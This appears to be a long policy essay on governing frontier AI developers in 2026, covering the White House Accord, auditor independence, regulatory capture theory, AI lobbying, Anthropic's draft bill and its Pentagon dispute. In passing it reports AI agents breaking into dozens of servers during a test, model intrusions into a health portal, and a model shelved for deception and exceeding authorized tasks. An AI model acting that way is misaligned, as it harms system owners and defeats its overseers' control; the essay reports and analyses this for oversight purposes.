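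The finding is less reassuring than the word "low" implies. If the risk is low because the models have limited ability, that reassurance weakens with each more capable model. People who read only the public version also had too favorable a picture of the monitoring.

Reviews of this kind can improve a report. METR also reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR (2026) published both the original review and an update that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make. How much the public can check still depends on the company. METR said its pilot study of four developers left out nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. But its November report on the speed of research at Anthropic came with a statement that the company had removed some of the findings that most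 influenced METR's view of the risk.

That November report found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI itself probably caused most of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, thought the evidence showed that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the deletions make METR's work harder to check. He said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Both reasons are plausible, though commercial sensitivity could also lead a company to hide something embarrassing.

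### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The US government endorsed this system of self-regulation on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for all AI, so the Accord covers the frontier models that exist now. The signatories were:

- Sundar Pichai of Google
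- Dario Amodei of Anthropic
- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta
- Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI (the Associated Press later named its chief executive, Sam Altman, instead)
- Elon Musk of xAI, which belongs to SpaceX
- Jensen Huang of Nvidia

The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the White House meeting without signing the accord, as did Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

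The text takes up one page, most of which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes. It calls for four "layers of controls and audits" at each company:

1. Internal controls monitor the abilities and alignment of models during training and use, especially in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical threats. They should also keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
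2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal and external reviewers and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Each company hires its own auditor rather than having the government appoint one. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common testing method. The auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended" by the company, so a developer with weak controls could pass if they worked as designed. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, similarly complained that companies can "define what counts as safety", in MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord*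 (2026).

The audit reports go to a committee of the company's own board. Görgen points out that no public authority receives them. None of the four layers requires a company to publish its audit or to withhold a model that fails one.

There is also no penalty for breaking the Accord. Trump called it "morally binding", and House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" without saying what they would be. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for the government committee that reviews foreign investments compares the Accord with that committee's agreements, which by law must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In the Accord, the companies "believe" that each of them "should" adopt the four layers, and the negotiator finds the word "will" only in their promise to meet regularly and establish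 standards. The criticism is fair but slightly overstated, because the text ends with a declaration that each company is "committed to doing this".

Even the promise to meet carries some legal risk. Competitors who agree on how fast to work may break antitrust law, and plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to "pace" development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Some signatories were already planning their own standards body.

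The Accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed on some with the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump created in October to coordinate AI policy. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out the dates:

| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up an internal safety team, engage an external auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls |
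| End of January 2027 | Adopt a set of minimum standards that the controls must meet |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and they may start a month before the companies have settled the standards the auditors are supposed to check. The board review is the least firm commitment, because the companies only "will aim" to hold it, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

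The dates are still an improvement, since reporters can ask each company on 1 January whether it has an auditor and who it is. It is less clear that the Accord would have prevented something like the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI already had monitoring, and its staff responded to an alarm in June but let the test continue. An outside auditor might have noticed that the company was too willing to continue, but under the Accord the auditor could only have told OpenAI's board.

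### What became of the 2023 commitments

In July and September 2023, the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from 15 companies on matters such as testing models before release, protecting model weights and helping people recognize AI-generated content. Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scores the 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed guide based on the eight commitments.

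The average score was a little over 50%. OpenAI did best, with 83%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

The study measured what companies disclosed, so a company that protected its weights well but said nothing about it would have scored badly. Some secrecy about security is sensible, which makes the 17% hard to interpret. OpenAI had the highest score in 2025 but the most serious known breach in 2026, so good disclosure evidently did not guarantee good control of its models. The safest conclusion is that outsiders could confirm only about half of what the companies had publicly promised the president two years earlier. The new Accord has even less detail to check.

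Companies have also disclosed incidents selectively. According to Görgen, OpenAI learned of the Australian health portal intrusion in August 2026 but did not tell the Australian government until September, through a public mailbox. Days later it published a protocol for reporting incidents and a list of incidents that omitted this one. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its own models' intrusions were best understood as the result of a configuration mistake, but later withdrew that claim.

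### When companies hold back

Companies do sometimes hold back a model over safety concerns. On 28 September 2026, the day before its president signed the Accord, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

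OpenAI probably lost only a modest amount by holding the model back. It gave up the chance to sell the model in October and whatever it had spent preparing the launch, but it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It also had a commercial reason not to release the model, because few businesses would want an agent that deceives them and exceeds its instructions. The decision shows that OpenAI's tests can stop a release when the model is also a questionable product. A model that customers badly wanted and that endangered only other people would better test the company's restraint.

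OpenAI also postponed its stock market listing, and Altman said the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions". Meanwhile, it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Private funding on that scale would make it much easier to delay a listing.

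Anthropic had planned to begin pre-training its next model in November. Pre-training is the long first phase in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Soon after the company's shares began trading on 19 November, its CEO, Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, he said that stopping AI development altogether was neither feasible nor desirable, but that the industry needed to slow down enough to proceed safely.

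UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* describes other changes Anthropic made at the same time. The company postponed some launches and the full internal use of an advanced model. It moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, with more than 100 others to follow. It also said it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It will also try waiting 14 days before using a new advanced model to help build later ones.

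It is hard to estimate how much the delay hurts Anthropic. The company risks falling behind if its rivals do not slow down too. But chips that are not training a new model can serve paying customers, so a delay might bring in money at first. Smaller-scale research also continued throughout. And the delay is small compared with the acceleration METR found. A company that works at twice its former speed but stops completely for six weeks makes as much progress in a year as it used to make in about 21 months.

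Outsiders struggle to tell restraint from ordinary delay, because companies postpone training for many reasons, including late chips, software faults and disappointing experiments. Training schedules are also internal, so the public mostly has to take the company's word for when a run would have started. A claim of restraint is more believable if the company names the problem in advance, says what must change before work resumes, and lets an independent examiner see the original schedule. OpenAI named a specific failing in a specific model. Anthropic moved staff and said it might extend the delay if the safety work had not produced proper results by January, which gives outsiders something to watch for but does not bind the company to wait. An evaluator embedded in the company could confirm much more than outsiders can.

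### Who can overrule the executives

Because the Accord relies on boards, it matters who chooses the directors. OpenAI and Anthropic have unusual structures meant to keep investors from having final authority. Both are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits.

At OpenAI, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of the business and can remove them. This power does not depend on the size of the Foundation's stake, which was about 26% when the current structure took effect in October 2025. Microsoft owned about 27% at that time, and employees and other investors owned the rest. The Foundation also has a safety and security committee that can halt a release. These checks were weaker at the outset than they looked, because most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the board of the business and were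 largely supervising themselves.

OpenAI's history gives another reason to doubt self-regulation. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. The board had full legal authority to fire him, but it lacked the support of employees, many of whom owned shares, and of investors whose money the company needed.

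Anthropic's equivalent of OpenAI's Foundation is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the company described it in 2023, the trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. Their special class of shares lets them elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority of the board. Unlike the Foundation, the Trust does not own a large part of the business, so its members do not benefit from a higher share price. But a large enough majority of the other shareholders can change the Trust's terms without the trustees' consent, which gives the trustees a reason to avoid decisions that most investors strongly oppose.

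The stock market listing changes who those investors are. Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, from people who can sell their shares as soon as they dislike a decision. A falling share price also hurts employees who own stock, and it was a revolt by employees that defeated OpenAI's board. Amodei announced the training delay only after the offering had raised its money, so the announcement did not put the offering at risk. The delay will be an early test of how much caution the new shareholders tolerate.

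Listing on a stock exchange also brings some outside discipline. Securities law penalizes companies that mislead investors, so a false statement about safety in a financial filing can have consequences that one in a voluntary framework does not. The protection is narrow because it covers investors' losses, not harm to the public, and a company can limit its exposure by warning of every possible risk. Görgen reports that about 80 of the 261 pages in Anthropic's prospectus were about risks, including "catastrophic or existential" ones. Shareholders of a public benefit corporation in Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, can also sue directors who fail to consider the company's public purpose. They need 2% of the shares if the company is private, but $2 million worth is enough if it is listed, so a single wealthy critic or a small fund could bring a case.

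The other developers that signed the Accord have no comparable foundation or trust. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, Google's founders control a majority at its parent company, Alphabet, and Musk controls SpaceX. A board committee at Meta can be independent in the usual sense that none of its members work for the company, but if it tried to block a release that Zuckerberg wanted, he could replace its members at the next election of directors.

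## How regulation can come to serve the companies it binds

A government agency could stop a chief executive when the company's board cannot, but economists have long warned that the agency can end up working for the company. The company cares more than anyone else about the agency that regulates it, so it will put more time and money into influencing that agency than the public will. Regulatory capture of this kind does not require a bribe or even a dishonest official.

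### Concentrated gains and scattered costs

The classic account is George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation*, from 1971. Many economists then assumed that governments regulate to protect the public. Stigler argued that an industry usually secures its own regulation and benefits most from it. He never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but the idea has been associated with him ever since.

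Stigler argued that a rule keeping newcomers out is worth more to an industry than a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms that want a share of it. His examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new major airline start up since Congress created it in 1938. He also cited Texas and Louisiana, which in the early 1930s let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad.

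Voters tolerate such rules because each voter loses very little. Stigler estimated that the US quotas on imported oil cost consumers $5 billion a year or more in higher prices, and thought $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as much. That was roughly $25 a year for each of the country's 205 million or so people. If 100 companies had shared the $2.5 billion, each would have gained $25 million. A company with that much at stake will hire lobbyists, while a citizen who spends a day studying oil quotas gives up time worth more than $25. The industry can also offer politicians the votes and money they need.

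Stigler claimed more than his evidence supported. The truck limits did follow the railroads' interests across the 48 states, but he admitted that his results on occupational licensing were not robust. ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, lists overclaiming as his article's first weakness. His theory also does not easily explain why Congress began deregulating airlines, trucking and railroads in the late 1970s if those industries controlled their regulators.

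### Bootleggers and Baptists

Stigler said little about people who campaign for a rule because they believe in it. The economist Bruce Yandle added them to the explanation in 1983 in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, which he wrote for a magazine sympathetic to deregulation. He was then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, as he recalls in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. The two groups in the title both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists did so on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, did so because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day.

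Baptists and bootleggers can support the same law without meeting or liking each other. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to vote for it, and the bootleggers have the money and motive to keep it in force. Yandle writes that industry and labor want "protection from competition, from technological change, and from losses" (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2025).

In AI, the obvious Baptists are people who fear a catastrophe, and the obvious bootleggers are large developers that could afford strict rules. The theory applies equally well to opposition to regulation. People who sincerely worry about losing to China give a respectable reason for having no rules, and companies that would rather not pay for safety tests profit from that argument.

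### A cost that only large companies can carry

A rule can keep newcomers out of a market without banning them. Suppose a law requires every AI company, whatever its size, to pay for an annual $20 million safety audit. The market has one large company and ten small ones, and each keeps 20% of its revenue as profit.

| | Large company | Each small company |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $10 billion | $50 million |
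| Profit before the law | $2 billion | $10 million |
| Cost of the audit | $20 million | $20 million |
| Result after the law | $1.98 billion profit | $10 million loss |

The large company can easily afford the $20 million audit, but the small ones close. If all their customers switch to the large company, it gains $500 million in revenue and $100 million in profit, so it is $80 million better off after paying for the audit. It benefits from the law as long as it wins more than a fifth of those customers. An executive at the large company could therefore support the audit without caring about safety.

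Even rules that most people would keep have come to serve some of the companies they bind. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two of the economist Sam Peltzman's examples. Established drug companies handle the cost of proving that a medicine is safe and effective far better than small ones do, and the banking rules that Congress passed in 2010 drove many small banks out of business. Less competition is a drawback of such rules, but patients may still be better off when drugs must be tested.

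An exemption for small companies removes most of the motive. If the law covered only companies with revenue above $500 million, the large company in the example would pay $20 million and gain no customers. California's SB 53, a disclosure law for frontier developers, has such an exemption, and Anthropic praised it when endorsing the bill. The cost of an audit is also less of a barrier at the frontier, because a newcomer that can pay $1 billion for a training run can probably find another $20 million.

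### Expertise and a shared outlook

Later scholars described less obvious kinds of capture. An agency that lacks its own experts may depend on the industry for facts (information capture). Its officials may also adopt the industry's views because they move in the same circles or admire the people they regulate (cultural capture). AI regulators seem especially exposed to both. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where technology changes fast, companies know much more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

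For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed people who work on AI policy about what they had seen. They held 17 interviews, one of them with a group, in January and February 2024. The interviewees were two current or former congressional staffers, five academics and researchers, six people from US think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, three from European think tanks and one from a British think tank. The researchers contacted nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, so the study lacks the companies' own account.

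Interviewees most often named agenda-setting, which came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Companies influence which problems officials discuss, for example by warning that regulation would mean losing an "arms race" with China. Thirteen interviewees mentioned direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners. Ten described influence over academics, who often need the companies' money and computing power. Nine said that companies manage information, for instance by withholding what is in their training data. Seven mentioned the status of company engineers and executives, whom officials treat as the real experts, and seven mentioned influence over the media.

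Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured US policy. Unlike Stigler, they mainly feared that companies would obtain weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using AI rules against competitors. One of the three said that developers had no reason to do this yet, because they had not found a way to make their products profitable. That reason no longer applies to a company like Anthropic, which now has a large business to protect.

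*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found little sign of capture in 2,664 public comments that US agencies received on 40 possible AI rules and policies. If companies were overwhelming officials with technical material, their comments should have contained more evidence than other commenters' did. At the same length, companies' comments contained less, while universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. But written comments are public, and a company can say more to officials in a private meeting.

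### Money in the 2026 midterms

Only four of Wei's experts called donations an important channel in early 2024, though another expected them to become one. In August 2025, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are groups that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections. It wanted a single, light set of federal rules in place of state laws. Advocates of stricter rules set up a rival network called Public First. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the spending and the results:

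| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their investment firm; Greg Brockman of OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Money spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

The win rates are a poor measure of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Neither network is a grassroots movement. Anthropic supplied half of the $80 million that one Public First group had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. OpenAI says it is independent of Leading the Future, but its global policy chief reportedly helped conceive the group (Los Angeles Times, *'I got crushed'*, 2026).

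Leading the Future planned advertisements about the economy and immigration that might not mention AI, a method it took from the cryptocurrency industry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Few viewers could have guessed who was paying. This is Stigler's argument in practice, because a policy that is unpopular when voters look at it directly can still win support in Congress if its backers spend their money on advertisements about other subjects.

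The most closely watched contest was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent $15 million for him. Bores lost despite the greater spending on his side. But the attack on him angered OpenAI's employees, and Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. Meta recovered $25 million of the $65 million it had put into politics. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, the next governor, who then endorsed state AI rules.

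Money evidently did not buy reliable control of politicians once the public was paying attention, and the industry appears to have noticed. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an Intercept analysis which found that the two networks put $50.7 million into primaries and then largely stopped, with only 5% of their direct spending going to contested general-election races. Fewer people vote in primaries, so the same money goes further there.

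### The bill that Anthropic wrote

A leak in October gave outsiders a rare chance to compare Anthropic's public and private requests. In June, the company had urged Congress not to block state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). It published a framework for such a law, then privately gave some congressional offices a draft bill, which Politico obtained and reported on 16 October. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes the main terms.

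Developers would have to test their frontier models, publish the findings and hire independent evaluators. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine each company periodically. The company could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the department.

The government could then block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. The department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal official could order a halt. Nathan Calvin, the policy advocate who had criticized Anthropic's weaker safety framework, read the full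 text and said that the department would also have to show that nothing less than a halt would work, and that the judge would have to consider the harm to the developer.

These conditions look very demanding when applied to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's agents broke into 41 servers, but they killed nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage. Commerce would have had to convince a judge that something far worse was about to happen. The draft did require companies to report a breach of this kind, and it let a judge stop a company from using a model internally as well as from releasing it.

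In return, the bill would have overridden state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. Calvin thought it would also stop state courts from suspending a dangerous model. Bores pointed out that Anthropic's own June framework opposed preemption unless the federal law was at least as strong as the framework, and he judged the draft weaker. OpenAI's proposals had a similar imbalance. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's June framework spelled out preemption far more fully than the tests, thresholds and evaluators meant to replace the state laws.

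A computing threshold decides which models such a law covers. Anthropic's June framework set it at 10²⁵ operations in training, according to Quartz (2026). The threshold exempts small companies, but it becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for the same abilities halved each year, then in three years a model as capable as one at the threshold today would need only an eighth as much, and the law would not cover it. Companies also have an interest in where the threshold is set. Wei's interviewees described attempts to raise the threshold in the European Union's AI Act so that the law would cover fewer models.

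The reaction was mostly hostile. The blogger thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, accused Anthropic of putting its business ahead of safety and collected other views. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, among the mildest critics, called the draft "pretty reasonable". He thought it gave auditors better access than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House, but was weaker on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns. He also said there was a respectable argument for limiting both powers, because a president who disliked one AI company could abuse them. Anthropic had reason to worry about this, since the administration had forced it to suspend its best models for nearly three weeks in June. Requiring a judge therefore protects against abuse, but it is also very convenient for Anthropic.

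Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied point by point, and thezvi quotes him in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the figures of $1 billion and 50 people came from California law. They do, but California uses them to define the risks that companies must plan for and report, not to limit when the government may step in. He said it was probably time to reconsider them. He promised to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model, and to offer proposals on requirements for evaluators. He said Anthropic was still considering stricter incident reporting and ways to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which a company looks for a lenient examiner. On blocking, he defended the role of the courts but agreed that the bar must not be so high that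 nobody ever uses the power.

Amodei has since gone further than Cimino. In an essay that thezvi discusses, he sets out five principles for legislation and writes that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements, with states free to go further in most areas. He also opposes any weakening of companies' liability. His position is a clear retreat from the draft, and it came after the leak. The episode supports Stigler's point that an industry does best when few people are paying attention. A simple remedy could be to require companies to publish any bill they draft for a legislator.

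### Inspectors on the company's payroll

Amodei has compared frontier models with airplanes, which must pass technical tests before anyone can sell them (quoted in Coin Insider). But aviation also shows how an inspection can fail when the inspector works for the company. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to check on its behalf. Boeing paid these employees, and from 2009 its managers also selected them.

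Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX. It pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane might stall, and it relied on only one sensor at a time. During development, Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful, but some of the FAA officials who decided on pilot training still had a description of the earlier, weaker version. They let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

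The House Transportation Committee's final report on the Boeing 737 MAX, published in 2020, found that some of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA had known of safety problems and had not told the agency. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, about four in ten respondents reported possible undue pressure. The FAA had the legal power to refuse the plane a certificate, but it lacked information because the people who had it depended on Boeing for their careers.

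Delegation does not always end this way. US airlines had an excellent safety record for years while the FAA relied on it. After the crashes, Congress kept the system but changed the incentives with a December 2020 law that gave the FAA a say in who does this work and set penalties for managers who interfere.

Evaluators under Anthropic's draft would be more independent than Boeing's inspectors because they would work for separate organizations, but they would still depend on the company they evaluate for their next contract. Bullock noted that the draft required them to register but not to hold a government license, and he expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. If a regulator assigned the evaluators and companies paid for them through a common fund, a company could no longer reward a lenient evaluator.

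### A FINRA for AI

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed something close to that. He would base it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees US stockbrokers and is funded by them. Mark Thomas had suggested the idea in Lawfare in April 2026, Google adopted a version in June, and Hassabis published his own essay in July. He told Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026) that developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and he wanted the body running by the end of the year.

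A private body can attract skilled staff with salaries that a government agency cannot pay, and it can quickly rewrite its tests whenever models change. Having one body test every company would also prevent companies from shopping around for a lenient evaluator.

But FINRA works under government supervision. It enforces securities laws that Congress wrote, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves its rules and can overturn its penalties. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) add in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that federal courts have tied FINRA's legitimacy to this supervision. However, they also quote the advocacy group Better Markets, which sees little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately.

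AI has no equivalent of the securities laws, so a new body would mostly enforce standards its own members had accepted. The body would also have no obvious supervisor. The White House considered putting it under the SEC, the only federal agency with explicit authority from Congress to oversee such bodies, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026). The SEC specializes in investor protection and has no particular expertise in biological weapons or escaped AI agents. Giving the job to a better-suited agency would take an act of Congress, the slow step the proposal was meant to avoid.

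A regulator funded by its members is also easier to pressure when it has few of them. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so it can withstand pressure from almost any one of them. If five AI companies shared the costs equally, each would supply a fifth of the budget, and a voluntary body would have to take seriously any company's threat to leave. A levy set by law would solve this problem, but it would again require Congress to act.

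Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the idea of a national AI regulator. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump that the idea was flawed. The Accord that most of their companies signed in September lets each signatory hire its own auditor instead.

### When a company asks for a rule

Under capture theory, a company's support for a rule does not prove that the rule is bad, though critics often treat it as proof. Wei and colleagues define capture as policy that harms the public interest and results from the industry's influence. A good rule that results from a company's lobbying meets only the second condition. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, whom Tran and colleagues cite, makes the related point that a match between a rule and one group's wishes does not prove capture.

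A company may also have an innocent reason to want a rule that binds it. In the race described earlier, a careful developer falls behind unless its rivals are careful too. Anthropic gave this reason for supporting SB 53, warning that competition could tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. But a cynical company might make the same request. One congressional interviewee told Wei that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, which costs them nothing and forces competitors to catch up.

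Sincere concern and self-interest can both lead a company to endorse a rule, so better evidence of its motive comes from cases where the two would lead to different choices. One such case is a rule that gives the company nothing in exchange for its support. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic backed a state safety bill whose AI provisions OpenAI opposed. A state bill cannot give Anthropic relief from other states' laws, so its support suggests sincerity, although a company that already publishes its safety tests gives up little by supporting a law that requires them.

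Private requests reveal more than public ones, and Anthropic did worse on them. Wei and colleagues report that many companies support regulation much less in private than in public, and the draft bill fits that pattern. Other useful evidence would be how a company reacts when lawmakers strengthen a bill it has endorsed, and whether it accepts penalties large enough to affect its profits. In October, Newsquawk (2026) relayed a Punchbowl report that disagreements with Anthropic had stalled a bipartisan Senate bill. This shows that the company has influence, but it could have objected because the bill was too weak or because it was too strict.

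A rule is better judged by who chooses the evaluator, what the evaluator can see and what happens to a model that fails than by whether companies are sincere. Even a reliable test of sincerity would not show whether the rule is good. Boeing's engineers presumably did not want their planes to crash, and the inspections failed anyway.

Companies that want no rules also warrant suspicion. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, observes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. This suggests that they usually find it more profitable to prevent regulation than to shape it, which most of Wei's experts also feared. The paper also argues that teachers, doctors and lawyers might try to capture an AI regulator to protect their jobs, which is a fair warning about a new agency.

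Blocking a federal AI law is much easier than passing one. A bill needs a majority in the House, in practice 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature, so opponents need to stop it at only one of these stages. They also leave critics less to examine. Anthropic's draft drew detailed objections within days because people could read it, but a company can persuade a committee chair never to hold a vote without writing anything down.

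## Whether governments may overrule a company's limits on use

The United States has no federal law on frontier models, so much of what the government may do with them depends on its contracts. These contracts can contain limits that Congress never voted on. In February 2026, the Defense Department tried to make Anthropic remove two such limits. Judge Rita Lin sets out the facts, most of which are undisputed, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

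### The two uses Anthropic refused

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial ones and eventually allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding.

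The two limits were written terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, and it could not see what the military asked Claude to do. The department did not treat the limits as a danger at first. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance while they were in force, after 18 months of vetting.

The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. Amodei told the department that Claude was not reliable enough to run a weapon by itself, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause,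 which left his negotiators little room to compromise.

The Pentagon said it did not want mass surveillance of Americans, which its spokesman, Sean Parnell, called illegal, or weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Going by their stated positions, the two sides mostly disagreed about whether a company could hold the government to those limits.

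### The threats and the designations

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. The threats are hard to reconcile because together they imply that the company is both essential and a danger to national security.

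Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth accused it of "arrogance and betrayal" and forbade anyone who does business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, the order barred a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude for its payroll. Government lawyers later told the court that contractors could still use Claude for their other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

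The government issued the formal designations on 3 March, under two procurement laws. It justified them to Lin's court with a four-page memo that Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote three days after the announcements. Michael wrote that the risk had increased partly because Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its designation letter, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

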